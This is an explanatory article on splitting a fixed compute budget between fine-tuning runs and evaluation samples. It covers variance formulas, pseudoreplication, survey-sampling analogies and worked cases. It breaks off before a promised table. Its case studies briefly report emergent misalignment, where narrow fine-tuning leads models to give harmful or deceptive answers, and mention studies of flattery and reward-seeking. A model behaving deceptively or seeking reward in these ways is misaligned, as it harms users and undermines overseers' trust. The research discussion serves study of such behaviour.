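# Allocating a fixed compute budget between more training runs and more evaluation samples

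## Training runs, evaluation samples and the two kinds of variation

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to give a model a skill or a manner. Researchers also use it to learn how a particular kind of training affects behaviour, for instance whether it makes a model more likely to flatter its users. Such an experiment has two stages. The experimenter first trains the model, then evaluates it by giving it a set of prompts, scoring the outputs and reporting an average.

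Results vary by chance both between training runs and between evaluation samples. A model retrained with the same data and settings will behave somewhat differently from the original. Two outputs from the same model for the same prompt will usually differ too, because a language model ordinarily picks each next word at random from a set of probabilities. Averaging over more training runs reduces the effect of the first kind of variation, and averaging over more outputs reduces the effect of the second. Both use computing time, or compute, and one training run can use as much as generating thousands of outputs, so an experimenter with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between them.

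### Recipes, runs, seeds and samples

A *recipe* is the full training procedure apart from its random choices: the base model, the data, and settings such as the number of training steps. A *training run* is one execution of a recipe and yields one trained model. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices. To repeat an experiment, the experimenter keeps the recipe and changes the seed.

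The seed controls different things in different studies. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) trained small agents to pick up objects in a grid world, and the seed fixed the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the agents' random actions during training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices. The seed set the starting values in those matrices and the order of the data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) included a stability check with five fine-tuning runs, where the seed determined which documents from one large generated pool went into each run.

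If every run uses the same dataset, that dataset is part of the training recipe, and the result applies to training on it. If each run draws its own dataset from a pool, the draw is one of the random choices, and the result applies to training on data from that pool.

An *evaluation sample* is one scored output from a trained model. The score can be a grade, or 1 if the output shows the behaviour of interest and 0 if it does not. Each sample comes from a particular run and is affected by that run's peculiarities. If a seed happens to produce a model unusually prone to flattery, that model's outputs will tend to be more flattering, however many are sampled. Statisticians call such samples *nested* in runs, as pupils are nested in schools.

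### The running example

A research team fine-tunes a language model and finds that it sometimes shows an unwanted behaviour. The behaviour appears in 20% of outputs, averaged over all the runs the training recipe could produce. Each run has its own true rate, which is the rate the team would see if it could draw unlimited outputs from that model. These true rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so one run might have a true rate of 13% and another 29%.

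A training run takes 20 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics processor) and an evaluation sample takes 0.01, so a run uses 2,000 times as much compute as a sample. The team has 200 GPU-hours. It could train one model and draw 18,000 samples from it, or train five models and draw 2,000 from each.

Every run is tested on the same fixed list of prompts, and each sample takes a prompt at random from that list, so all the figures in the example concern behaviour on those prompts. A claim about prompts in general would bring in another source of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as draws from a much larger imaginary population, so the choice of questions adds to the variance. Reveron-Fonseca's formula likewise has a term for the differences between test maps, which applies only to claims about new maps. Only more prompts would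 shrink a term of that kind; more training runs or more outputs on the same prompts would not. With a fixed list the term disappears, and a run's unusual behaviour on a few of the prompts counts towards that run's true rate.

### The variance of the overall mean

The *run-to-run spread*, written τ, is the standard deviation of the true score across runs of one recipe, which is 8 points in the example. The *sampling noise*, written σ, is the standard deviation of individual sample scores within one trained model. For yes-or-no scores, a model with a true rate p has a sampling variance of p(1 − p). At 20% this is 0.16, so σ is 0.4, or 40 points. σ is a little lower for runs below 20% and a little higher for runs above it, but 0.4 is close enough for planning.

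Let the team train k runs and draw n samples from each. The score of sample j from run i is then

score = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the recipe's true average, aᵢ is the amount by which run i departs from it, and eᵢⱼ is the further departure of the single output. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, define a recipe's true value in the same way, as the expected result of training under it, with a random error added each time someone actually does so.

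The variance of the overall mean follows in two steps. Averaging the n samples of one run leaves aᵢ untouched, because all n share it, and cuts the variance of the output-level departures from σ² to σ²/n. The measured score of one run therefore has variance τ² + σ²/n. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, reach the same division through the law of total variance, separating the noise that remains under a fixed trained model from the variation across training runs. Averaging over k independent runs then divides everything by k:

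variance of the overall mean = τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

The standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is the square root of this sum.

The first term is the variance from training only k models. It doesn't contain n, so taking more samples from each model can't reduce it. The second term is the variance from sampling only some of the outputs those models could give. Its denominator, kn, is the total number of samples, so this term is the same whether 10,000 samples come from one run or fifty. Adding runs shrinks the first term, and if n stays the same, it also shrinks the second because each new run adds n samples.

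With a single run the first term is a floor. The standard errors below are in percentage points.

| Samples from one run | Standard error for that model's rate | Standard error for the recipe's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| 18,000 | 0.3 | 8.0 |

Increasing the samples from 100 to 18,000 makes the middle column about thirteen times smaller but reduces the last column by less than one point. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes the same pattern for image generators. Drawing ten times as many samples from one run reduced the variation within that run by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) but did not change the spread between runs. If the team instead trains five models and draws 2,000 samples from each, it gets 10,000 samples rather than 18,000, but the standard error for the recipe falls from 8.0 points to 3.6. Five is not the best number of runs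 for this budget, and finding the best number takes a further calculation.

### Claims about a model and claims about a recipe

The two error columns in the table apply to different questions, and both are legitimate. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished statements about the *artifact*, the particular trained model that was tested, from statements about the *procedure* that produced it. They studied BERT, a widely used language model that most researchers knew only through a single released copy. To support statements about the procedure, they trained and released 25 models that differed in their initial weights and in the order of their data. Their L(s), the expected score of a model trained with seed s, is the run's true score, and their θ, the average of L(s) over all seeds, is the recipe's μ.

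A claim about one trained model does not involve τ. If a company wants to know how often a model it is about to release misbehaves on the chosen prompts, the other models it might have trained are irrelevant. The run's departure aᵢ is part of what the company wants to measure, so the only error left is σ/√n, which can be made as small as needed by adding samples. Miller's standard errors are of this type. For yes-or-no scores, his formula is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the measured rate. With a rate of 20% and 18,000 samples, it gives the 0.3 points in the table. The formula has no term for retraining because Miller is measuring given models.

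A claim about a recipe has the form "training on this data produces this behaviour". It predicts what will happen when somebody else runs the same training, or when the same team runs it again, so aᵢ is an error and τ²/k belongs in the calculation. Most research claims about fine-tuning have this form, even when the experimenter has trained only one model and reports only its score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe how they had been concluding that B was worse from "recipe A scored x" and "recipe B scored y". This assumes that a second run of A would also score x, which they had never checked.

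The wording of a result often leaves unclear whether the claim is about one trained model or about the training procedure. "The fine-tuned model shows the behaviour in 20% of outputs, plus or minus 0.6 points" is a sound statement about the model that was tested, where 0.6 points is roughly two standard errors. "Fine-tuning on this data leads to the behaviour in 20% of outputs, plus or minus 0.6 points" understates the margin of error by a factor of more than twenty-five.

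### Pseudoreplication

Researchers in other sciences call the error in that last statement *pseudoreplication*, which means counting repeated measurements of one thing as if they were independent evidence about the class it belongs to. In machine learning, it usually means treating samples from one training run as independent evidence about a recipe.

The term "pseudoreplication" comes from the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (1984), he imagines a researcher who wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different speeds at depths of one metre and ten metres in a lake. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at one metre and eight more at a single spot at ten metres, and a month later a statistical test finds a significant difference. The test is valid, but it only shows a difference between the two spots, and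 two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. In a fine-tuning experiment, the depth corresponds to the recipe, the spot to the training run and the bags to the samples.

According to Hurlbert, the error is to put all the bags in one place and then make an inference about depths. Drawing 18,000 samples from one model and then making an inference about recipes is the same error. Neither design is an error in itself.

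Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, distinguish the *experimental unit*, to which the researcher independently applies a treatment, from the *observational unit*, which the researcher measures. Only experimental units count towards the sample size. To test whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice, a researcher could weigh one male and one female brain five times each, or five male and five female brains once each. Both plans give ten measurements, but only the second helps answer the question. In fine-tuning, the recipe is the treatment and the run is the experimental unit. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, explicitly treat the training run as the unit of replication, and copies of the model saved during a run as repeated measurements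 of it.

Blainey, Krzywinski and Altman (2014), in *Replication*, express the information in nested samples as an effective sample size, the number of fully independent measurements that would be equally informative. In their simulation of gene expression in mouse cells, 48 measurements had an effective sample size of 48 when each came from a different animal, but only about two when all came from one. If the team in the running example trained a fresh model for every output, each output would show the behaviour with probability 20% and so have a variance of 0.16. The average of 25 such outputs would have a variance of 0.16/25, or 0.0064, which equals τ². So 18,000 samples from one run carry about as much information on the recipe's average as 25 outputs from 25 separately trained models, and a million samples from that run would carry hardly any more.

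The mistake does the most damage in comparisons. Suppose two recipes have the same true average, and the team trains one model under each and draws 18,000 samples from each model. The models' true rates will typically differ by several points, since the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 11. A test that treats the samples as independent evidence puts the standard error of the difference at 0.4 points, so any gap wider than about 0.8 counts as significant. If true rates follow a bell curve across runs, the result will be significant about 94% of the time. It will usually be correct that the two models differ, even though the recipes have the same average.

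The standard remedy is to reduce each run to one number and compute the statistics across those numbers. Krishnamachari (2026) recommends this in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, with the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and claims a million data points, but has only "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The team with five runs would take the standard deviation of its five measured rates and divide it by the square root of five. The result covers both terms of the formula without separating them, because the measured rates have variance τ² + σ²/n.

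For the same reason, the spread between measured scores is somewhat larger than τ. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* scored each of its five runs on roughly 200 to 245 samples, and notes that the spread between the scores reflects evaluation as well as training. In the running example, 200 samples per run would give a measured spread of about 8.5 points, compared with a true spread of 8.

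None of this helps an experimenter who has trained only one model. Lazic and colleagues point out that no statistical analysis after the fact can repair replication at the wrong level. Samples from a single run can be used to estimate σ but not τ, so the experimenter must either limit the claim to that one model or get a value for τ from somewhere else.

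## Calculating the split from costs and variances

An experimenter who has a value for τ can calculate the split. The combination of runs and samples that gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget depends on the compute needed for each training run and each evaluation sample, and on the variance between runs and between samples within a run. Survey statisticians solved the same problem decades ago to decide how many villages to visit and how many households to interview in each.

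### The formula

Write c_run for the cost of one training run, c_sample for the cost of one evaluation sample and C for the budget. The team wants the k and n that minimise

variance = (τ² + σ²/n)/k

while spending exactly the budget:

k(c_run + n·c_sample) = C

Once the team has chosen n, the budget determines k, because k = C/(c_run + n·c_sample). Substituting this into the variance and multiplying out gives

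variance × C = τ²c_run + σ²c_sample + n·τ²c_sample + σ²c_run/n

Only the last two terms depend on n. The term n·τ²c_sample grows with n, because money spent on samples is no longer available for runs. The term σ²c_run/n shrinks with n, because each run's score becomes more exact. Their product stays the same whatever n is, and two positive numbers with a constant product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives the best number of samples per run:

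n* = √(c_run σ² / (c_sample τ²))

With this value the four terms form a perfect square, so

minimum variance = (τ√c_run + σ√c_sample)²/C

Sanders (1991) derived optimal numbers of this kind in *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory*, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products. Applied here, the inequality also implies that, at the best split, training's share of the budget equals the share of the variance that comes from run-to-run differences.

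The best number of samples per run, n*, does not depend on the budget C, so a team with twice the compute should train twice as many models and draw the same number of samples from each. n* grows with the square root of the compute needed for each training run, so quadrupling that compute only doubles n*. Halving τ also doubles n*.

### Solving the running example

The team pays 20 GPU-hours for a run and 0.01 for a sample. The variance of a yes-or-no score at 20% is 0.16, which includes both kinds of variation. Subtracting the 0.0064 that comes from differences between runs leaves σ² = 0.1536, slightly below the rounded planning value of 0.16. Then

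n* = √(2,000 × 0.1536/0.0064) = √48,000 ≈ 219

A run with 219 samples takes about 22.2 GPU-hours, so 200 GPU-hours is enough for nine runs. Training nine runs leaves 20 GPU-hours for sampling, enough for 222 samples per run.

| Runs | Samples per run | Share of budget spent on training | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 10% | 8.0 |
| 3 | 4,667 | 30% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 50% | 3.6 |
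| 7 | 857 | 70% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 500 | 80% | 2.9 |
| 9 | 222 | 90% | 2.8 |

A tenth run would use up the budget and leave nothing for evaluation.

The standard error changes little near the optimum, so the team loses almost nothing by training eight models instead of nine. If fractional runs were possible, drawing twice or half as many samples per run as n* would raise the standard error by about 2%, and drawing four times or a quarter as many would raise it by about 10%. For any costs and variances, setting n too high or too low by a factor of two raises the standard error by at most about 6%. Since n* is inversely proportional to τ, guessing τ wrong by a factor of two has the same small effect. But a single run with 18,000 samples uses more than eighty times n*, and its standard error is nearly three times the minimum.

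When the run-to-run spread is smaller, more of the budget should go to samples. If τ were 1 point instead of 8, n* would be about 1,790, and the best plan would be five runs with 2,000 samples each, for a standard error of 0.60 points. Nine runs with 2,000 samples in total would give 0.95 points, because that is too few samples when the runs hardly differ. One run would give 1.04 points.

A single run is the best choice only when the spread between runs is below about 0.15 points. At that spread, one run with 18,000 samples is as precise as two runs with 8,000 each. The second run halves the variance from run-to-run differences but uses compute that could have provided 2,000 more samples. With these compute requirements, the best number of runs is therefore nine at a spread of 8 points, five at 1 point, and one below 0.15.

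### The household-survey version

*Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, credits the Indian statistician Mahalanobis with rigorously formulating cost and variance functions for survey design in 1944. Hansen and Hurwitz, at the US Census Bureau, published the basic theory of two-stage sampling in 1943. In a two-stage survey, statisticians first select clusters, usually villages or city blocks, and then households or people within each. A cluster corresponds to a training run and a household to an evaluation sample, because interviewers have to travel to every new cluster and neighbours tend to resemble one another.

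Kish's 1965 textbook expresses the best number of households per cluster as

m = √((C₁/C₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

where C₁ is the cost of adding a cluster, C₂ is the cost of adding a household, and ρ measures how alike households in one cluster are. For samples nested in runs, the matching quantity is τ²/(τ² + σ²), the share of the total variance that lies between runs. In the running example that is 0.0064/0.16, or 0.04, so (1 − ρ)/ρ is 24. This equals σ²/τ², and the formula again gives 219.

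In *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, Pettersson and Sisouphanthong applied the formula to a survey in Laos in 2002. It covered 15 households in each of 540 villages, and two interviewers stayed in each village for a month to help families keep a spending diary. Adding a village cost about $95 in urban areas and $149 in rural ones, and adding a household cost $24, so the cost ratios were only 3.9 and 6.1. Given how similar they expected neighbours to be, the best number of households per village was eight or nine in urban areas and five to seven in rural ones. In rural areas, a better split would have given the same precision for 75 to 88% of the fieldwork cost. But they doubted that the rural number could fall by much, because interviewers who had to stay the whole month would have had too little to do.

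The flat optimum also appears in real surveys. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, compared the number of women interviewed per cluster in eight countries with the calculated optimum for estimating contraceptive use. Haiti's survey had 33 women per cluster instead of the optimal 13, and its standard error was 11% larger than necessary. Ethiopia's had 34 instead of 15, and its standard error was 9% larger. In the other six countries, the increase was below 5%.

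In the same data, the best number of women to interview per cluster depends on the question. If adding a cluster costs ten times as much as adding an interview, Aliaga and Ren's figures give an optimum of six or seven for whether a birth had medical attendance, because neighbours share a clinic or lack one. The optimum is 31 for recent infant mortality, which varies much less from place to place. A survey team has to compromise on one number for all its questions. A team that fine-tunes models can save them and later draw more samples for some measures than for others, but the number of runs is still the same for every measure.

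Fine-tuning also differs from surveys in its cost ratio, which can run into the thousands, compared with 4 to 52 for the surveys above. It therefore needs far more samples per run than a survey needs households per village. There is also no natural limit on the number of seeds or outputs, so fine-tuning avoids the special cases listed in the university lecture *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling*, where the formula gives more households than a cluster contains or more clusters than the country has. As the lecture cautions for surveys, the answers still need rounding to whole numbers, and n can't go below one.

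### Adding prompts and judges as sources of error

With more than two sources of variation, the calculation needs a longer variance formula, which generalizability theory provides. Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for educational tests. A *G study* collects data in which the possible sources of error vary, and estimates the variance due to each. A *D study* then uses those estimates to predict the precision of other designs. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) illustrates the approach with an investigator who wants to measure writing proficiency. The investigator first describes the essay topics and raters she would be willing to use, before deciding how many of each to use.

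The same theory applies when every trained model answers the same prompts, a layout that statisticians call a *crossed* design. With k runs, m prompts and r outputs per prompt from each run, the variance is

τ²/k + σ²_prompt/m + σ²_run×prompt/(km) + σ²_output/(kmr)

The σ²_prompt term is the variance that arises because some prompts provoke the behaviour more than others in every model. It counts only in claims about prompts in general. The σ²_run×prompt term is the variance from particular models responding unusually to particular prompts, and σ²_output is the variance from randomness in generation.

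Suppose the team in the running example wants to make a claim about prompts in general. It writes new prompts at negligible cost, gives each run the same set, and draws one output per prompt. It doesn't repeat prompts, because a new prompt takes the same GPU time and reduces more of the variance terms. If differences between prompts account for 0.05 of the 0.1536 variance, the best plan is eight runs with 500 prompts instead of nine with 222, and the standard error is 3.0 points.

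Rounding to whole numbers matters more in small designs. *The optimum allocation of measurements in balanced random effects models* (1991) gives the example of an examination with a budget of $3,000, where having one rater mark one question for all examinees costs $80. The budget pays for 37 question–rater combinations. The error variance is the sum of 3.421 divided by the number of questions, 1.140 divided by the number of raters, and 11.850 divided by the product of the two. Twelve questions with three raters and nine questions with four raters both give an error variance of 0.994, so the examiners can choose between these designs on other grounds.

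*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the method to language-model evaluation. In one application, language models judged other models' answers on the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice of judge contributed 44% of the variance and disagreements between judges over particular answers another 17%, while the wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only another 5%.

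Messing also tested the approach on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with a known answer key. In a 30-question pilot, most of the variance came from differences between questions. The calculated plan therefore put the budget into new questions and varied the prompt wording only when the questions ran out. Asking each question three times instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same number of calls. Messing's formula has no term for retraining because the study evaluates existing models, but a team that trains its own can add τ²/k.

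### Comparing two recipes

Most fine-tuning experiments compare recipes, such as training with and without a suspect set of documents. If the two arms use independent seeds, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances. If both arms have the same compute requirements and spreads, each gets half the budget and n* stays at 219. A total of 200 GPU-hours covers four runs per arm with 500 samples each, which gives the difference a standard error of 5.8 points, about twice that of a single recipe. A real gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 16 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level.

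When the arms of a comparison differ in cost or variance, each should get a share of the budget proportional to its τ√c_run + σ√c_sample. This rule is related to the one Neyman published in 1934 for dividing a survey sample among regions or other strata. In the running example, if one arm is the original model before fine-tuning, that arm needs no training runs and should get only about 9% of the budget.

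The experimenter can also use the same seeds in both arms and compare the results seed by seed. Let γ be the correlation between the true scores of two runs that share a seed. If both arms have the same spreads, then

variance of the difference = 2(τ²(1 − γ) + σ²/n)/k

With a correlation of γ = 0.9, four runs per arm would give a standard error of 2.2 points instead of 5.8, using no extra compute. The standard error stays at 5.8 if γ = 0 and rises if γ is negative.

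Correlations between arms that share seeds can be high. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a government to set taxes in a simulated economy of 100 households, with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both arms. Correlations between the arms ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the training goal and the outcome measured. When the goal combined output and equality, the paired analysis put the effect on a standard index of wealth inequality between −0.052 and −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave a range from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that each seed steers learning towards one of a few tax regimes, and that the basic income makes only local adjustments within that regime.

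There is less reason to expect this from language models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that sharing only the initial weights or only the data order between pretraining runs added no detectable correlation between the resulting models. Two recipes with different data can't share the full data order, so they are in a similar position. Sharing seeds takes no extra compute, but relying on it means using a paired test. With four seeds, that test estimates the spread from only four differences, which raises the threshold for significance from 2.45 standard errors to 3.18. Unless a pilot shows a clear correlation, the team should budget as if γ were zero.

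### A worked case: 60 runs in a grid world

Reveron-Fonseca's grid-world experiment illustrates the calculation with measured variances. It compared two small agents that had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball while seeing only the area in front of them. One was an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from step to step, and the other was an MLP, a network without memory. Reveron-Fonseca trained both on the same 30 seeds, for 60 runs in all, tested each trained model on 64 fixed maps, and replayed it three more times with new random action choices.

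The LSTM succeeded in 84.0% of final tests and the MLP in 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 points (95% interval 20.8 to 29.5). The LSTM did better on 29 of the 30 seeds and tied on the other. Testing the models again barely changed the averages, so a single evaluation was unbiased but noisy.

For one episode played by the MLP, the variance components were 0.0032 for the seed, 0.0911 for the map, 0.0184 for the interaction of seed and map, and 0.1313 for evaluation noise. A run's score is an average over 64 maps, which divides the noise by 64, to about 0.0021, but leaves the seed component unchanged. The seed is the smallest component for a single episode, but it adds more variance to a run's score than the noise does. Evaluation noise made up 37% of the variance between the MLP's scores, 16% for the LSTM, and 25% for the gap between the two models' scores.

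The study also examined two other ways to summarise a run. One was the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the agent learns earlier or better. The other was whether the agent had "acquired" the task, defined as reaching a success rate of at least 75% in two consecutive checks during training. Reveron-Fonseca used the variance components to calculate how many shared seeds an experimenter would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size.

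| Measure | 10-point gap, one evaluation per run | 10-point gap, three evaluations | 5-point gap, one evaluation | 5-point gap, three evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final test success | 11 | 9 | 43 | 36 |
| Area under the learning curve | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| "Acquired" verdict | 93 | 46 | 369 | 183 |

Evaluating each run three times saves few seeds when measuring final success, because most of the variance comes from real differences between runs. It halves the number of seeds needed for the yes-or-no verdict, because 76% of that variance is evaluation noise. Re-evaluating the same 30 saved LSTMs changed the verdict for 8 of them. A few lucky or unlucky episodes can change the verdict for any run whose success rate is close to the threshold. The area under the curve removes much of the noise by averaging over all of training, but a 10-point gap in area is not equivalent to a 10-point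 gap in final success.

An LSTM took 6.4 minutes to train and an MLP 4.7, and the three replays of a run took about one minute in total. At the run counts above, detecting a 10-point gap in final success takes about two hours on the study's laptop, with or without the extra evaluations. For the verdict, the extra evaluations cut the time from about 17 hours to 10. Putting the same figures into the formula for n* gives about two evaluations per run for final success and about seven for the verdict. The models and running times are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the ratio of evaluation noise to seed variance.

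Testing on a fixed set of maps limits the precision of claims about maps in general, just as the σ²_prompt term limits it for prompts. An experimenter needs 21 seeds to estimate the gap to within 5 points on the 64 test maps, but 178 to do so for maps in general. No number of seeds can give the MLP's own success rate on maps in general to within 5 points, because the choice of maps alone leaves an uncertainty of about 7 points either way.

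Sharing seeds brought almost no benefit here. The figure of 43 seeds implies that the gap had a standard deviation of about 11.7 points across seeds, compared with about 12.0 for independent runs with the measured standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. The two networks have different shapes, so a shared seed does not give them the same initial weights.

The calculation also can't explain why a gap exists. When Reveron-Fonseca gave an MLP of the LSTM's size the current time step as an extra input, the MLP came within 3.3 points of the LSTM on new maps. Most of the apparent advantage of memory therefore came from knowing the time. Running more seeds would have confirmed the gap without revealing this cause.

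### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that costs are linear, so the tenth run costs as much as the first. It still works if there are one-off expenses, such as preparing the data, which a team can subtract from the budget first, or a fixed cost for loading each model before evaluation, which counts as part of c_run. Other cost structures change the answer. Aliaga and Ren also consider surveys in which travel costs grow with the square root of the number of clusters, which makes the best number of interviews per cluster depend on the budget. If prices are more complicated, for example because large orders of computing time are discounted, a team can compute the standard error for every number of runs it can afford and choose the number that gives the smallest error.

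This calculation is for estimating the recipe's average. A team that cares about the worst model a recipe might produce, or how often a run turns out badly, needs a different calculation, and its best choice may be far from n*.

The formula also needs a value for τ, which is its weakest point. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong warn that the mathematics can seem more precise than uncertain costs and variances justify. Because the optimum is flat, an estimate of τ that is wrong by a factor of two does little harm, but an estimate from a few runs can be much further off, and it can be zero. Even with 30 seeds, the 95% interval for the seed variance of Reveron-Fonseca's "acquired" verdict ran from 0 to 0.082. As τ approaches zero, n* grows without limit and the formula allocates the whole budget to a single run. If the true spread in the running example were 8 points, a team that used this allocation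 would have a standard error of 8.0 points instead of 2.8, and could not detect the problem from its one run.

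## The case for more training runs

A team that trains only one model can't measure how much results vary between training runs, however many outputs it samples. Some researchers conclude that evidence from separate training runs is scarce in most machine-learning experiments, and that a team should spend compute on several runs before it spends more on evaluation. This view predates today's language models. By 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues had split the variation in benchmark results into parts due to the algorithm, the data and the implementation. Four studies from 2026 provide newer numbers, although one supports the argument less well than it first appears to.

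### Twenty-five image models from one recipe

The largest measurement comes from image generation, where the usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its features. The experimenter fits one bell-shaped distribution to the features of real photographs and another to those of the generated images. FID is the distance between the two distributions, so it scores a whole set of images, and lower is better.

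*The FID Lottery* trained 25 models with the same recipe, each with a different seed. It then generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each model and computed the FID of each set. The average FID was 34.74. The means of the 25 runs had a standard deviation of 0.438, while the ten scores from a single run had a typical standard deviation of 0.137. Retraining therefore moved the score 3.2 times as much as generating a new set of images did.

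Each score already uses 50,000 images, so 0.137 corresponds to σ/√n, the noise that remains in a run's score after a large evaluation, rather than to σ itself. The ratio of 3.2 therefore depends on the size of the evaluation as well as on the training. With 5,000 images per score, the noise would rise to about 0.43 under the square-root rule, and the two standard deviations would be almost equal.

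With 50,000 images, more evaluations of the same run barely reduce the standard error. One evaluation of one run gives the recipe's average FID with a standard error of 0.46. Nine more evaluations of that run reduce this to 0.44, whereas nine more runs with one evaluation each reduce it to 0.14. If a run takes 1,000 times as much compute as an evaluation, the formula for n* gives about ten evaluations per run. But using ten instead of one lowers the standard error for a given compute budget by only about 4%.

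These errors are large compared with the differences that researchers report. According to *The FID Lottery*, published methods routinely differ by 0.1 points. For a model with an FID of about 15, the 95% margin of error for a single run is ±0.38 points, and by the study's formula it takes 15 runs to bring that below 0.1. Comparing two recipes with the same precision takes about twice as many runs of each. A lucky run can also make training look more efficient than it is. Among runs of the largest model in the study, the best had the same score after 1 million training steps as the worst had after 2 million.

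The experiments behind the study took about 100,000 GPU-hours in total, which helps to explain why panels of this size are rare.

### Three seeds for a Greek reasoning model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos came to the same view after fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. Accuracy barely improved, so they built five more training sets to try to fix the problem. Eventually they trained a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family three times with the same LoRA recipe, changing only the seed. The three resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, commonsense and logic.

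The 7.7-point range is wider than any effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured, none of which exceeded 7 points. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. Generating more outputs from each model could not have revealed the problem, because they evaluated with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. Repeating the same questions would have produced essentially the same answers.

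They compare the spread between runs with a sampling error of ±3.4 points, which reflects the choice of these particular 1,000 questions, and call the training variation roughly twice as large. The ±3.4 appears to be the half-width of a 95% interval, because the average score on 1,000 right-or-wrong questions has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Dividing 3.4 by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 1.7 points. The standard deviation across the three runs is 4.4 points, about 2.5 times as large. Comparing 4.4 directly with 3.4 would wrongly suggest that the two sources of error are nearly equal. Their conclusion therefore holds and is slightly stronger than they put it, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

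The choice of questions can't easily explain the low run either. Even if each model had answered its own random set of 1,000 questions, the difference between the highest and lowest scores would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the observed difference is more than three times that.

One accuracy effect was statistically significant, a 6.9-point change in score from a second training phase that added examples without written reasoning. That change is smaller than the gap between two runs of the same recipe with different seeds, so a single pair of runs could not have established it. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it across 15 separately trained models, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

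The three seeds agreed closely on some other measures. All three models reasoned in Greek throughout, and their reasoning had typical lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words. The lengths are better evidence of stability, because the rate of reasoning in Greek was already 100% and could not go higher. But the share of answers without the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%, and the 41% came from the run with the lowest accuracy. Whether one run is enough can therefore depend on which measure a claim is about.

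### A million responses and two seeds

*Emergent misalignment* is a side effect in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) looked for it in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They scored more than a million responses across several benchmarks, learning rates and stages of training.

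Each open model had just two seeds, and one model had results from only one of them. Each seed produced two copies of the model, one trained on insecure code and the other on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, giving 720 outputs, which a language model rated from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect of the insecure code is the average rating of the secure copy minus that of the insecure copy. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, three with only one seed, and six with neither.

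Each of these significance tests compares two particular trained models. For a claim about training on insecure code in general, the standard remedy is to treat each seed's effect as one data point. DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the largest effects, then has two data points, 3.06 and 4.42. Their average is 3.74, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to 12.4, which extends beyond the largest gap possible on a ten-point scale. For Qwen3-235B, the other model with two significant results, the interval is −0.1 to 2.3. Few readers would doubt that DeepSeek-V3.1 changed, but two runs give almost no information about how much the effect varies. If the spread between seeds stayed the same, such an interval would be about 3.6 times narrower with three runs and about seven times narrower with five.

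The three models with one significant seed are weaker evidence for the importance of runs than they seem, because a difference in significance doesn't show that the seed decided whether misalignment emerged. One result can fall just below the threshold for significance and another just above it when the effects are nearly the same. If both seeds had the same true effect, and each test had a 50% chance of detecting it, exactly one of the two would be significant half the time.

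The right test is whether the two effects differ from each other. An effect and its p-value together imply a standard error. For Llama-3.1-70B, an effect of 0.99 with a p-value of 0.051 implies a standard error of about 0.51. If the other seed's standard error is similar, the difference of 1.07 between the seeds has a standard error of about 0.72, which is not enough for significance. The same calculation for all three models, and for one that Schreiber and Goldstein class as showing no emergent misalignment, gives these results:

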